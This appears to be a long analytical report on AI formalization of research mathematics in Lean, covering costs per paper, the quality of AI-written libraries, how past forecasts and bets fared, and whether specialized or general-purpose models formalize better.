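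Studies of actual papers give lower figures. *Paper2Lean* reports tokens instead of dollars, about 111 million per paper. A million tokens cost between $0.70 and $1.20 on average in three other projects (the textbook project, *Beyond the Library*, and Garg's project), because most of the tokens were for rereading text, which is cheap. At those prices, formalizing a paper in *Paper2Lean* would have cost about $80 to $130.

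| Based on | Cost per paper | Cost of 50,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues, for 25 pages | $5,000 | $250 million |
| *Beyond the Library*, main theorems only | $1,950 | $98 million |
| Garg | $900 | $45 million |
| *Paper2Lean*, at the token prices above | $80–130 | $4–7 million |

The lowest estimate leaves out the cost of the supporting library, which could be the larger expense for mathematics as a whole. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that AI would have to formalize between 1,000 and 10,000 textbooks before people could formally state the vast majority of modern research theorems. At $100,000 per textbook, that would be a one-time cost of between $100 million and $1 billion.

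Human checking would be a recurring cost. If each paper has 25 statements and an expert spends ten minutes on each statement, each paper takes about four hours to check. Checking 50,000 papers a year would take more than 200,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 115 people. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $10 million a year, more than the computing cost in the lowest estimate.

Money is no longer much of an obstacle to formalizing a single paper. Many research grants could cover $5,000, and most could cover a few hundred dollars. Finding people who know both the field and Lean well enough to check the statements may be harder.

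### Thin libraries and messy code

The effort needed to formalize a paper still depends heavily on its field. Of Garg's four unfinished papers, two need results about computational complexity that no Lean library had, one needs more of the theory of random processes, and one needs a convergence theorem for a common optimization method. Two of the papers he finished took well over 100,000 lines each, many of them to set up the measure theory behind the papers' equations. Min and colleagues name numerical analysis as another area where most of the work would be building the missing theory.

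AI can build the missing theory, as the Fermat run showed, but so far it tends to build it for one purpose and organize the code poorly. In the combinatorics textbook, agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of partition three times. When they noticed, they wrote a fourth definition for all the chapters to share. Two chapters eventually switched to it, but the third had 8,000 lines of code that relied on its own definition, so the agents kept that one and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

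Garg calls his library "AI Slop". It has nearly a million lines, the code is longer and messier than a person would have written, and nobody has validated its shared definitions. He doubts that libraries with careful human editors can take in code like this. Somebody may also have to repair it when Lean changes, as Anthropic did with the Fermat proof.

Some evidence suggests that later work can still build on AI's code. *Paper2Lean*'s supporting library came largely from M2F, and all 20 papers drew on it. In *LeanMarathon*, the agents reused all 59 parts of one finished formalization, unchanged, when they moved on to two harder theorems from the same paper. But in both cases the later work was close to the earlier work and the same kind of system did both, which is much easier than writing definitions for other people to use in their own projects.

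### Which levels has AI reached?

| Level | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One famous theorem, with special effort | Reached | Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis |
| Any paper whose prerequisites are in a library | Partly reached | The proofs nearly always succeed, but the statements aren't reliable enough |
| Any paper at all, including missing prerequisites | Untested | No study has used a random sample |
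| A formal version as the normal companion of a new paper | Partly reached | Common for results from AI companies, unusual elsewhere |

The second verdict could soon change to "reached". In *Paper2Lean*, the formalizations of all twenty papers compiled, and a specialist could have corrected the unfaithful statements in an afternoon or two per paper. But an author who doesn't read Lean can't yet trust the resulting formalization.

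The third is harder to judge. The Annals Challenge suggests that AI can often prove deep theorems once someone has stated them, and some of those proofs rely on much modern mathematics. *Beyond the Library* took cited results as axioms for most of its papers. Neither study shows what happens when an AI is given an ordinary paper from a neglected field and has to write all the definitions itself.

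The fourth depends on who is publishing. AI companies often supply Lean code with their results. Among mathematicians who write their own papers, Taylor's count of colleagues suggests that doing so is spreading but still far from normal.

A test of the third level would be fairly cheap. Somebody could draw 100 papers at random from a month of arXiv mathematics, give an AI system a computing budget of, say, $5,000 for each, and pay independent experts to compare the resulting statements with the papers. The computing would cost at most $500,000. If 80 of the papers were formalized correctly, the true rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to determine whether AI can formalize most new papers.

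## Which forecasts were right, and why did the others miss?

Most people who predicted when a famous theorem would be formalized guessed too late, some by decades. Forecasts about formalizing arbitrary research papers have not yet resolved. Forecasts about AI and mathematics in general have also tended to underestimate the pace of progress, though a few, which people seldom mention, overestimated it.

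### The scores

In this table, "early" means that AI got there well before the forecaster's date, and "late" means that the date passed first.

| Forecast | What AI had to do | AI was |
|---|---|---|
| Urban, 60% of library lemmas by 2024 | Prove statements already in formal language | Almost on time (58.4% unaided) |
| Urban, 80% of the same lemmas by 2034 | The same | Undecided |
| Urban, most textbooks by about 2033 | Understand them and fill their gaps | Undecided, probably early |
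| Urban, half of textbook statements by 2039 | Translate statements, without proofs | Probably early, by 13 years |
| Urban, Fermat by 2050 | Formalize one famous theorem | Early, by 24 years |
| Tao, useful by about 2029 | Help an author formalize a paper | Early, by about 3 years |
| Manifold traders, 15% for 2025 | Formalize five recent results unaided | Apparently late, as they expected |
| Buzzard, no path by 2029, perhaps a tool by 2031 | Formalize one famous theorem | Early, by 3 to 5 years |
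| Manifold traders, 63% by the end of 2028 | The same | Early, by 2 years |
| Avigad, better than people "soon" | Prove theorems | On time for some famous problems |
| Borcherds, "pretty close" | Formalize much of existing mathematics | Undecided |
| Kontorovich, 2030–2035 | Help build libraries for many core areas | Undecided |
| Marcus and Brundage, end of 2027 | Formalize 20 papers close to existing libraries | Undecided |
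| Marcus, Metaculus and Manifold, 2029 | Formalize arbitrary papers | Undecided |

Degenne gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored. Urban would win his Fermat bet, because 2026 is before 2050. But he also meant 2050 as a rough estimate, and that estimate was much too late.

### Why Fermat doesn't settle the open forecasts

A system that can formalize only 5% of hard papers could still succeed on one chosen at random, so a single success can't rule out a success rate that low. Anthropic also didn't choose its theorem at random, and it kept trying after its first attempts failed.

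On the other hand, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is much more than one ordinary paper. Buzzard wrote on Xena that the agents had to develop Fontaine theory, a tool for studying symmetries in number theory. The run is therefore strong evidence about number theory that somebody has already written up in detail, but much weaker evidence about other fields, such as symplectic geometry. In his Xena post on the Annals Challenge, Buzzard called stating anywhere near all recent *Annals* theorems in Lean a "formidable challenge". Some main theorems mention objects like the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, which somebody has to define in Lean before anyone can state the theorem.

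Collections of many results are better evidence, but they also have problems. Fewer than half of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI has since retracted three of those without it because of a sign error, according to Xena. Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization* listed 128 "missions" on the platform that the Fermat agents used, each based on a result from a paper or textbook. Of these, 101 (79%) were complete, which would pass Manifold's 75% rule. But people chose which results to propose, and an unfinished mission may just be new.

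Marcus's forecast about 2029 hasn't failed, though it looks wrong now. The 95.8% on Metaculus is only what forecasters expect, and he could still be right. A prediction that AI will do something by 2029 can come true at any time, but it can't fail until 2029 is over. In 2026, the only forecasts with future deadlines that anyone can settle are those AI has already fulfilled, which makes sceptics look less accurate than they may turn out to be.

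### Three explanations for the slow forecasts

The first explanation is that forecasters expected people to write the missing library material. This fits Buzzard's April talk very well, since AI agents wrote the missing definitions four months later. It also fits what he and Degenne have said since. In October 2026 both signed the essay by Avigad and colleagues, who are sympathetic to formalizing all of mathematics but worry that people will do it too fast and cause lasting damage. By then the concern was that AI would fill the libraries with bad code, rather than that it couldn't fill them.

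But the explanation doesn't fit Urban, who chose 2050 even though he expected machines to do much of the formalizing. The worries about libraries also had some basis, as Garg's four unfinished papers show.

A second explanation is that forecasters extrapolated from human effort. As 张 (2026), in *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, reported for a Chinese science newspaper, Buzzard originally thought that his project would take ten years. He also said that Fermat might be ten times harder to formalize than the sphere-packing results. At the speed of Gauss's two-week run on the 24-dimensional case, the same estimate of difficulty gives a much shorter time:

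| Basis of the estimate | Time to formalize Fermat |
|---|---|
| Buzzard's original estimate | 10 years |
| Ten times the sphere-packing run | About 20 weeks |
| Pages per week in Meta's textbook run | Just over 4 weeks |
| What happened | 11 days |

Even the crude machine-based estimates were too slow. The trend in the size of Math, Inc.'s projects was also too slow, because the Fermat proof was already longer in mid-August than the trend implied for October. The comparison with 11 days is a little unfair, because that figure excludes failed attempts and the time spent building the platform, but human effort was clearly the wrong thing to extrapolate from. This second explanation accounts for Buzzard's original ten-year forecast better than for his later one, because he had considered the four-week estimate in April and rejected it.

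The third explanation is that nobody foresaw many agents sharing one project. To see how much this matters, suppose that Anthropic ran 50 agents and that one agent could have done all their work in sequence. It would have needed

```
11 days × 50 = 550 days
```

and finished in February 2028. Buzzard would still have been wrong about 2029, and Urban would have been 22 years off instead of 24. Parallel work explains why the run took days, but it isn't needed to explain why the forecasts missed.

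The calculation assumes that a lone agent could keep track of a proof this long, which is doubtful, given how Anthropic's first attempts failed. Forecasters might reasonably have expected that problem to last longer. They had less excuse for overlooking large teams of agents, since Meta had already used such a team on a textbook when Buzzard gave his talk.

Another, simpler reason is that most outsiders could only try models weaker than the ones inside the companies. On First Proof, the February test of ten research questions, the organizers found that the best public models could prove only two. Outside groups that combined several models managed one more. OpenAI and Google together solved perhaps eight (Howlett 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Undisclosed human help could explain part of the gap, though Google said there was none. The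 Fermat agents also ran on an unreleased model. Someone who carefully tested the available chatbots and extrapolated from the results would therefore have started too low.

### The Olympiad bets

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, against at least 16% for Yudkowsky. They staked no money, only "epistemic credit", which they measured in bits. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get

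```
log2(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit
```

and if it didn't, Christiano would get log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano admitted that he had never worked in the field and that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.

In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano agreed that he had lost. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon. Yudkowsky hadn't really expected it either, as his forecast was 16%. Early traders in a Manifold market on the question did better than both men. One of them bet the price down from 58% to 40%, but even a 40% forecast would have scored 1.3 bits more than Yudkowsky's.

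Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the exam had included one more hard problem, Christiano would probably have won. He had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which it failed to solve in 2025.

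The unclear deadline could also have affected the result. In the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders were unsure whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or that summer's Olympiad. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both mentioned the end of the year early in their discussion, but Christiano wanted to count only an AI built before the exam. If the systems had fallen one problem short in July and a better model had appeared in the autumn, the two deadlines could have produced different winners.

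Some people correctly expected a gold medal, but their reasons turned out to be only partly right. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar in the early days of GPT-4. The bettor thought models already had good intuitions about what to try, and that a better search method would let them improve by practising wherever a machine could check the answers. *A prediction on AI and mathematics* gives a similar reason, "almost unlimited self-play", for expecting superhuman AI mathematicians within ten years.

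Training with Lean, which checks proofs, did help AlphaProof. But OpenAI's 2025 system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the method was not specific to the task. The bettor's reasoning fits formalization better, because Lean's error messages guided the Fermat agents at every step.

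### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, bet the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt that by March 2030 the best AI models would be able to produce number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. Besiroglu staked $250 and Litt staked $750, so the bet made sense for Litt only if he was at least 75% sure of winning. Under the terms listed in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the models had to work alone, with $100,000 of computing for each paper, and Litt would be the judge. One lucky paper would not be enough, though Litt said that something like an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be.

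By February 2026, Litt expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*. Two months later, traders still gave Besiroglu only a 63% chance of winning, even though the judge had said who he thought would win. One trader had put Besiroglu's chance below 10% because public models kept making basic mistakes.

Litt conceded the bet in early August, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten open questions, although AI has not met the bet's terms. He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that the *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper, but that he expected the models to reach the standard very soon. The Riemann hypothesis was solved three months later, but Alpöge had guided the early work, so even that might not have counted as autonomous.

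Litt was wrong about what was holding AI back. On an Epoch AI podcast, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates to January 2026, he said the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. The Fermat run overcame that obstacle in August, at least for formalization. Litt told Be Giant that the missing abilities had been easier to acquire than he expected, and that models hadn't needed some of them because their other strengths compensated.

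He also wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models' best work covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". Similarly, success in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem may not show that AI can formalize arbitrary papers.

### Riemann, FrontierMath and a good guess by Tao

Just before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was around 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many forecasters don't update their numbers regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Shafto's forecast of "2027-2028?" for the Millennium Prize problems was much closer. After the proof, traders may have overcorrected. The price of a real-money contract on P versus NP, another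 Millennium Prize problem, being solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction but thought 5% had been too low.

Terence Tao did better in 2023, when he predicted that "2026-level AI, when used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author" in research (quoted in AI Beat's *the 2026 prediction*, 2026). He got the date about right, but "trustworthy" was optimistic, at least in March 2026. That month, Litt told Howlett that the models in First Proof had solved perhaps eight problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

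Forecasts of fast progress on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems, were wrong. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters, one of whom noted a recent score of 49%, and resolved No. But the Yes forecasts may have been only months too early. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by September 2026 AI systems had solved every problem in the benchmark's research-level Tier 4 at least once, and Epoch AI called the tier saturated. That is an easier standard than one model scoring 85%, since different systems can each contribute a few solutions.

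On the podcast with Litt, one of the Epoch AI hosts extrapolated the trend and guessed that models would saturate FrontierMath by "the end of next year". That meant 2026 or 2027, depending on whether they recorded the episode before or after New Year, so simple extrapolation again produced a reasonable forecast.

### The forecasts that people forget

Forecasts that were too fast often look right later, once AI catches up with them, but forecasts that were too slow do not. Litt told Be Giant that many claims about AI's mathematical ability were "dramatically overhyped" when he made his bet, but that many had since come true. A claim in early 2025 that AI could do professional mathematics was wrong at the time but would have looked right by late 2026. People also keep retelling the most spectacular misses, such as the forecast of 2050 for Fermat's Last Theorem, and have little reason to repeat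 bold predictions that didn't come true.

We can reduce this bias by looking only at questions whose deadlines have passed, though there are few here. The results are mixed, with no huge surprises. AI won Olympiad gold by 2025. Without human help, it fell slightly short of Urban's 60%. It also didn't reach 85% on FrontierMath, and apparently didn't formalize five recent results unaided by 2025.

The big errors came from forecasts that looked many years ahead. Urban allowed 29 years to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, and it took five. Buzzard allowed ten, and it took less than three. People seem to have been reasonably good at judging what AI would do within a year or so, but they expected anything further off to take much longer than it did. If that pattern holds, the open forecasts for 2030 and beyond, like Kontorovich's for the libraries, are more likely to be too slow than the bet about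 2027 is.

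## Does formalizing research mathematics require a general-purpose model?

Formalizing research mathematics seems to require a model trained on a broad range of text, but probably not one that is good at most kinds of work. These two properties are easy to confuse because the strongest formalizers are general-purpose models that have both. But a company could take a model trained on much of the internet and train it further on Lean, so heavily that it became useless for anything else.

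### Szegedy's route to general AI

In 2019 Szegedy, then at Google, expected formalization to lead to general AI rather than follow from it. He considered mathematics to include anything people can specify precisely, such as the behavior of a program or a physical model. He therefore thought that a system that could learn to reason in every area of mathematics could probably learn all the sciences too, "once they are formalized precisely".

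It would be simpler to build a machine that works only with formal statements and never reads human text. Szegedy thought such a machine might be possible but would be hard to evaluate and use. It would need a wide range of formal theorems to practise on, and people had formalized only a tiny part of mathematics. It would also develop its own web of definitions, and nobody could easily talk to it or understand its results. To use it in a new field, people would first have to formalize that field by hand.

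AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, argued that self-play would not work for mathematics until somebody had defined what makes a statement interesting, because a program that invents its own theorems can generate true statements forever (1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on) without finding one that anybody cares about. Until then, the safest source of targets was the mathematics that people had already written, nearly all of it in ordinary language.

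Szegedy therefore wanted the machine to learn to read, which he thought would make it a better prover. A stronger prover can fill larger gaps in a written argument, so it can confirm more translations, which then give it more to learn from. He concluded that it would be easier to build a system that learned reading and proving together than one that learned either alone.

In his design, one neural network would take an image of a page and predict roughly where its formal version should lie in a mathematical space that places similar statements close together. Another would explore outward from known theorems until it reached a true, non-trivial statement near that point. Each match would become training data. He chose this approach because he thought translating sentences directly would be too brittle. He acknowledged that the loop could fail if the first translator was too weak, if the system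 trained on its own mistranslations, or if it never got beyond one field.

If the loop worked, he expected it to produce a superhuman AI mathematician first. Developers could then build its reasoning into other AI systems, including ones with perception. He predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, or by about 2029.

Christian Szegedy was still working on autoformalization in 2025 and still expected it to lead to superintelligence. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), a podcast summary, describes autoformalization as a source of checkable data for training models that surpass human scientists "in specialized domains".

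The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from mathematics to everything else. It depends on somebody formalizing the other subjects, but many questions people reason about, such as whether a customer's complaint is fair, have no agreed formal description, so even a perfect prover couldn't settle them.

### General models came first

Companies trained language models on general text and code, and those models turned out to be able to formalize mathematics. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) reports that a lack of paired formal and informal texts had long held the field back. Language models could produce such pairs, or translate without special training. Direct translation worked, especially once models could use Lean's error messages to correct themselves. The model behind the Fermat run was also general-purpose.

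Yang and colleagues still doubted that more training on ordinary mathematical text would be enough for advanced mathematics. Worked solutions to research problems are scarce, and a computer can't easily check a proof written in English. As of December 2024, these methods had succeeded mainly on school mathematics. Seven months later, a general-purpose OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score on olympiad problems while working in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues hadn't ruled this out, since they called it an open question how far models could get by reasoning for longer before answering.

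Szegedy's loop did appear in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025) started with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. They trained a version of Google's Gemini on these translations, then had it translate problems that already had a correct formal version. AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one. When it succeeded, they added the translation to the training data, which eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

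Gemini then turned about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones for AlphaProof to train on. As Szegedy had predicted, the prover improved the translator, which in turn supplied the prover with training problems. But the loop started from a general model that could already read mathematics, and it produced a very good solver of competition problems, not a general reasoner.

### Why a formalizer might need broad abilities

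Mathematical writing is more ambiguous than it looks. Szegedy noted that papers rely on textbooks for basic terminology, use the same word in slightly different senses, and contain mistakes that a human reader corrects without thinking. In the online discussion of Gauss that Poiroux started, Rute gave a tiny example of what can go wrong:

```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

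In this line, Lean takes 1/2 to be 0, though any reader would take it to mean a half. Nothing in the line mentions real numbers, so Lean defaults to natural numbers, for which division rounds down. Lean accepts the proof, and the mistake shows up only when a later step depends on 1/2 being a half.

A formalizer also has to know, or find out, what the author left unstated. When Gauss formalized the 24-dimensional sphere-packing theorem from the original paper, it searched the literature on its own as needed, according to Math, Inc. A model trained only on Lean files could have made little use of that literature.

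Much of the remaining work is software engineering, such as searching libraries, running code and repairing files. Specialized training can damage these skills. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports that models trained to write Lean proofs lose the ability to use external tools or to work with people. General models can work with little specialized training. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) describes ordinary language models proving theorems in Minilang, a redesigned proof language, without training on Minilang proofs. They needed only an interface for editing a proof's structure instead of its unfamiliar text.

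Long projects also require planning and memory. Ordinary software can supply part of what the model lacks, since the Fermat agents succeeded once a shared platform kept track of their work.

Lean's feedback can also make up for careless reasoning. In one olympiad solution, Harmonic's system Aristotle wrote an English argument that confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. It fixed the error while translating the argument into Lean. Lean can't correct a misread theorem in the same way. Broad reading ability is therefore probably needed most for statements and definitions, which are also the parts that builders of specialized systems most often left to people.

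### How specialized were the specialized systems?

AlphaProof was the narrowest of the well-known provers. Its network had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. It learned from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, and finally by trial and error in Lean. Its only input was the current state of a Lean proof, and its output was tactics to try next, so it couldn't read a paper.

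Gemini translated the training problems for AlphaProof. It also guessed answers to olympiad questions that ask for one, so that AlphaProof could rule out the wrong guesses, and wrote many of the variations of a hard problem that AlphaProof trained on before attempting the original. The translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips, compared with 80,000 for AlphaProof's main training.

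Even so, people translated the 2024 olympiad problems by hand. On its first attempt, the translator correctly translated only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems. That was accurate enough for training, because AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem, but far too inaccurate for formalizing a paper. Hubert and colleagues add that research mathematics requires new concepts, whereas competition problems use a fixed set of concepts. AlphaProof therefore shows that a narrow model can prove hard theorems, but not that one can formalize research.

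Its companion AlphaGeometry relied even less on human examples. Trinh, Wu and He (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained it on computer-generated theorems. A program can generate endless suitable problems in plane geometry, but there is no obvious way to do the same for mathematics as a whole, for the reason Szegedy gave about interesting statements.

Aristotle is much less narrow. *Aristotle* (2025), by the company's own team, describes training a pretrained language model on Lean proofs. At the 2025 olympiad, the team used a model with over 200 billion parameters. The system writes a proof in English, divides it into lemmas, translates these into Lean and searches for a proof of each. If some lemmas fail, it revises the list and tries again. A separate program handles geometry. People translated the olympiad problems into Lean, but the system wrote the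 formal statements of its own lemmas.

Aristotle has also done well outside competitions. It found four false exercises in Terence Tao's analysis textbook and proved all the others that the team gave it, although the book defines integers and sets in its own way. This is encouraging because provers learn largely from Mathlib and might struggle with other definitions, as *TaoBench* (2026) points out. More recently, Aristotle found and checked the first proofs of some new results about additive bases, which are sets of numbers whose sums cover a given range. According to *Positivity and negativity for $h$-bases for $n$* (2026), which has an author at Harmonic, a mathematician then studied these proofs and developed new ones for the paper.

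Gauss became known in September 2025 for formalizing the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes are below a given number and puts a tight bound on the error. Lichtman and Han (2025) say in *Gauss* that this completed a challenge Kontorovich and Tao set in January 2024. Gauss took about three weeks, while a volunteer project on the prime number theorem had taken about 18 months. Rute thought the comparison a little unfair because many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they went.

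People also did much of the thinking for Gauss by writing the detailed plan, splitting up steps that were too hard and checking the most important statements. Math, Inc. counts about 1,100 theorems and definitions in the project, but Rute found only around 30 definitions, all basic. In the discussion, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had trained its own model or built software around existing ones. The project is good evidence for the method, but it provides little evidence on whether a specialized model is enough.

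AIProver is the best evidence for specialization, because it takes ordinary mathematical text and has to produce both the statement and the proof in Lean. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) started from Leanstral-1.5, an open-weight Mistral model with 119 billion parameters. They trained it to represent the English and Lean versions of a theorem in similar ways, then rewarded it for Lean code that compiled, was complete and stated the right theorem. Stating the right theorem with an unfinished proof earned 0.50 points, while a complete proof of an unrelated theorem earned 0.30.

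They too used general-purpose models to do this. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote English versions of the formal theorems in the training data. Another leading coding agent repeatedly rewrote AIProver's harness, the software around the model.

| System | What was specialized | What came from general models | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A small prover that trained in Lean | Gemini's translations, guessed answers and practice problems | Translated the olympiad problems |
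| Aristotle | Training on Lean proofs, proof search, a geometry program | The pretrained language model | Translated the olympiad problems |
| Gauss, 2025 | The software that guided the formalization | Probably the language model | Wrote the plan and checked key statements |
| AIProver | Training in translation and proof, a tailored harness | English training texts, improvements to the harness | Supplied the theorems and proofs |

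AlphaProof and AIProver show that a system can need a general model during development without needing one to run. The finished AIProver can run on a university's own computers without Claude, but nobody could have built it this way before general models were good enough to prepare its training data. This kind of narrow formalizer therefore can't arrive long before general models with that ability, though those models need not be good at most other work.

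Companies may all have started from general models partly because they already had them, which made this the cheapest option. Their choice shows that the approach is practical, but it is weaker evidence that a general model is necessary.

### Comparisons on the same theorems

Jana and colleagues compared AIProver with 39 other systems on 771 theorems and their proofs. Most came from the library of the proof assistant Mizar, and none had a public Lean version. Each system had four attempts at each theorem and succeeded if at least one attempt compiled, was complete and, according to two AI judges, stated the right theorem.

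| System | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialized prover, one reply | 0.4% |
| StepFun-Formalizer with Hilbert | Specialized translator and prover | 3.9% |
| Aristotle | Specialized agent | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model, one reply | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | General model, one reply | 25.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | General coding agent | 34.1% |
| AIProver | Specialized agent | 36.7% |
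| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | General coding agent | 41.9% |
| The same, with Numina-Lean-Agent | General agent with a harness for Lean | 72.5% |
| The same, with AIProver | General agent with a specialized helper | 79.8% |

The older specialized provers scored badly mainly because they were trained to prove statements already written in Lean. Adding a specialized translator hardly helped. The specialized models were also much smaller than the general ones, so specialization doesn't explain the whole gap.

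AIProver does much better. It beat Codex overall, and in number theory it scored 67% to Claude Code's 57%. In logic and related fields, it scored 25% to Claude Code's 33%. It is also cheap, at about $0.32 per attempt. A specialized formalizer can therefore match good general agents on this task, at least when it starts from a large language model.

The highest score came from combining the two, with Claude Code planning the work and AIProver writing the Lean code. Most of the rise from 42% to 80% was possible without AIProver, since Claude Code reached 72.5% with Numina-Lean-Agent, a harness that supplies Lean tools but no specially trained model. AIProver was more useful to the weaker agent, Codex, which reached 62.4% with it and 44.5% with Numina.

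In the same tests, newer general models roughly doubled the success rate of OpenGauss, a harness from Math, Inc. The rate rose from 20% to 42% when Codex switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-Sol, and from 27% to 54% when Claude Code switched from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 5. Specialization had a similar effect on Leanstral, whose success rate rose from 15.7% in its first harness to 36.7% as the finished AIProver. The labs may also have trained their newer general models on more Lean, so some of those models' gains could come from specialization too.

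These figures come from the team that built AIProver, and the judges were AI models. Claude may also have had an advantage, since Claude Code wrote most of the English texts from the formal originals. That could affect the ranking of the general agents, but it can hardly explain why both improved so much with better Lean tools.

Two other studies had seemingly conflicting results on whether general models or specialized provers are better. *Ax-Prover* gave general models tools for working with Lean, and they beat leading specialized provers on most of its datasets but were only competitive on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. In *MathAdv* (2026), general models such as GPT-5.4 had only modest success, while the best specialized prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, had a success rate of 21.88%. Training and search raised one DeepSeek prover's rate from 1.25% to 16.56%.

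Access to Lean probably explains much of the disagreement. *MathAdv* itself stresses the value of developing a proof through exchanges with Lean instead of writing it in one go. In tests by Jana and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 23% with a single reply and 42% as an agent. If a specialized prover can search but a general model can't run its code, comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of its tools.

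### Does formalization show that an AI is general?

Marcus included formalization among his tests for AGI, treating it as a sign of general ability. The test works only if narrow systems fail it. No system has clearly passed his version, which requires formalizing arbitrary proofs, so the only evidence comes from partial successes.

AlphaProof was excellent at proving theorems but could not take a question about a film or a novel as input, so skill at proving formal statements is not evidence that a model is general. Formalizing a paper is better evidence, because it involves reading, but AIProver outperformed a general coding agent after training aimed at this single task. Ability is uneven even within formalization. According to an expert review cited by Jana and colleagues, Claude repaired individual proofs well but designed definitions poorly in one formalization.

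A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the sign. Suppose that someone gives a new AI system a 10% chance of being general, and that a general system would pass the test 90% of the time. (All the numbers here are invented.) If a system that isn't general passes only 5% of the time, a pass is strong evidence:

```
0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%
```

But if such systems pass 60% of the time, because companies have trained them for it, a pass means much less:

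```
0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%
```

In 2022 the first assumption seemed reasonable, because no AI could do the task and the people who could were highly educated. It becomes less reasonable as companies train models specifically for Lean. Marcus had some protection against this, because a single system had to pass at least three of his five tests and a narrow formalizer would have passed only one.

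### What would a narrow formalizer look like?

The clearest evidence that formalization doesn't require broad competence would be a system that formalizes new papers as well as the best general agents but does badly at unrelated work. Researchers could test AIProver on drafting contracts, answering customers' emails and planning a trip, and compare it with the original Leanstral and a general agent. The benchmarks above can't test this because they contain only mathematics. *Ax-Prover* describes provers that lost the ability to use tools, which suggests that a system with very uneven abilities is possible, although those provers don't formalize papers.

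Showing that a formalizer doesn't need broad training data would be harder. Somebody would have to train a model only on mathematics and code, without a general model to prepare its data, grade its work or design its harness, and then test it on ordinary research papers. AlphaProof's network started from roughly this kind of data, but AlphaProof relied on Gemini for everything that involved reading. Success would show that broad data is unnecessary, but failure would be harder to interpret because the team might have had too little data or compute.

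## Can AI master formal mathematics years before it automates most work?

AI could plausibly master formal mathematics several years before it takes over most paid work, mainly because a computer can easily check a proof but can't check most of what people do at work. By December 2026, AI was ahead of schedule in mathematics, and there was little sign of broad automation. But an AI that can solve almost any checkable problem might speed up AI research, in which case the gap between the two could be short.

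### Hilton's forecast

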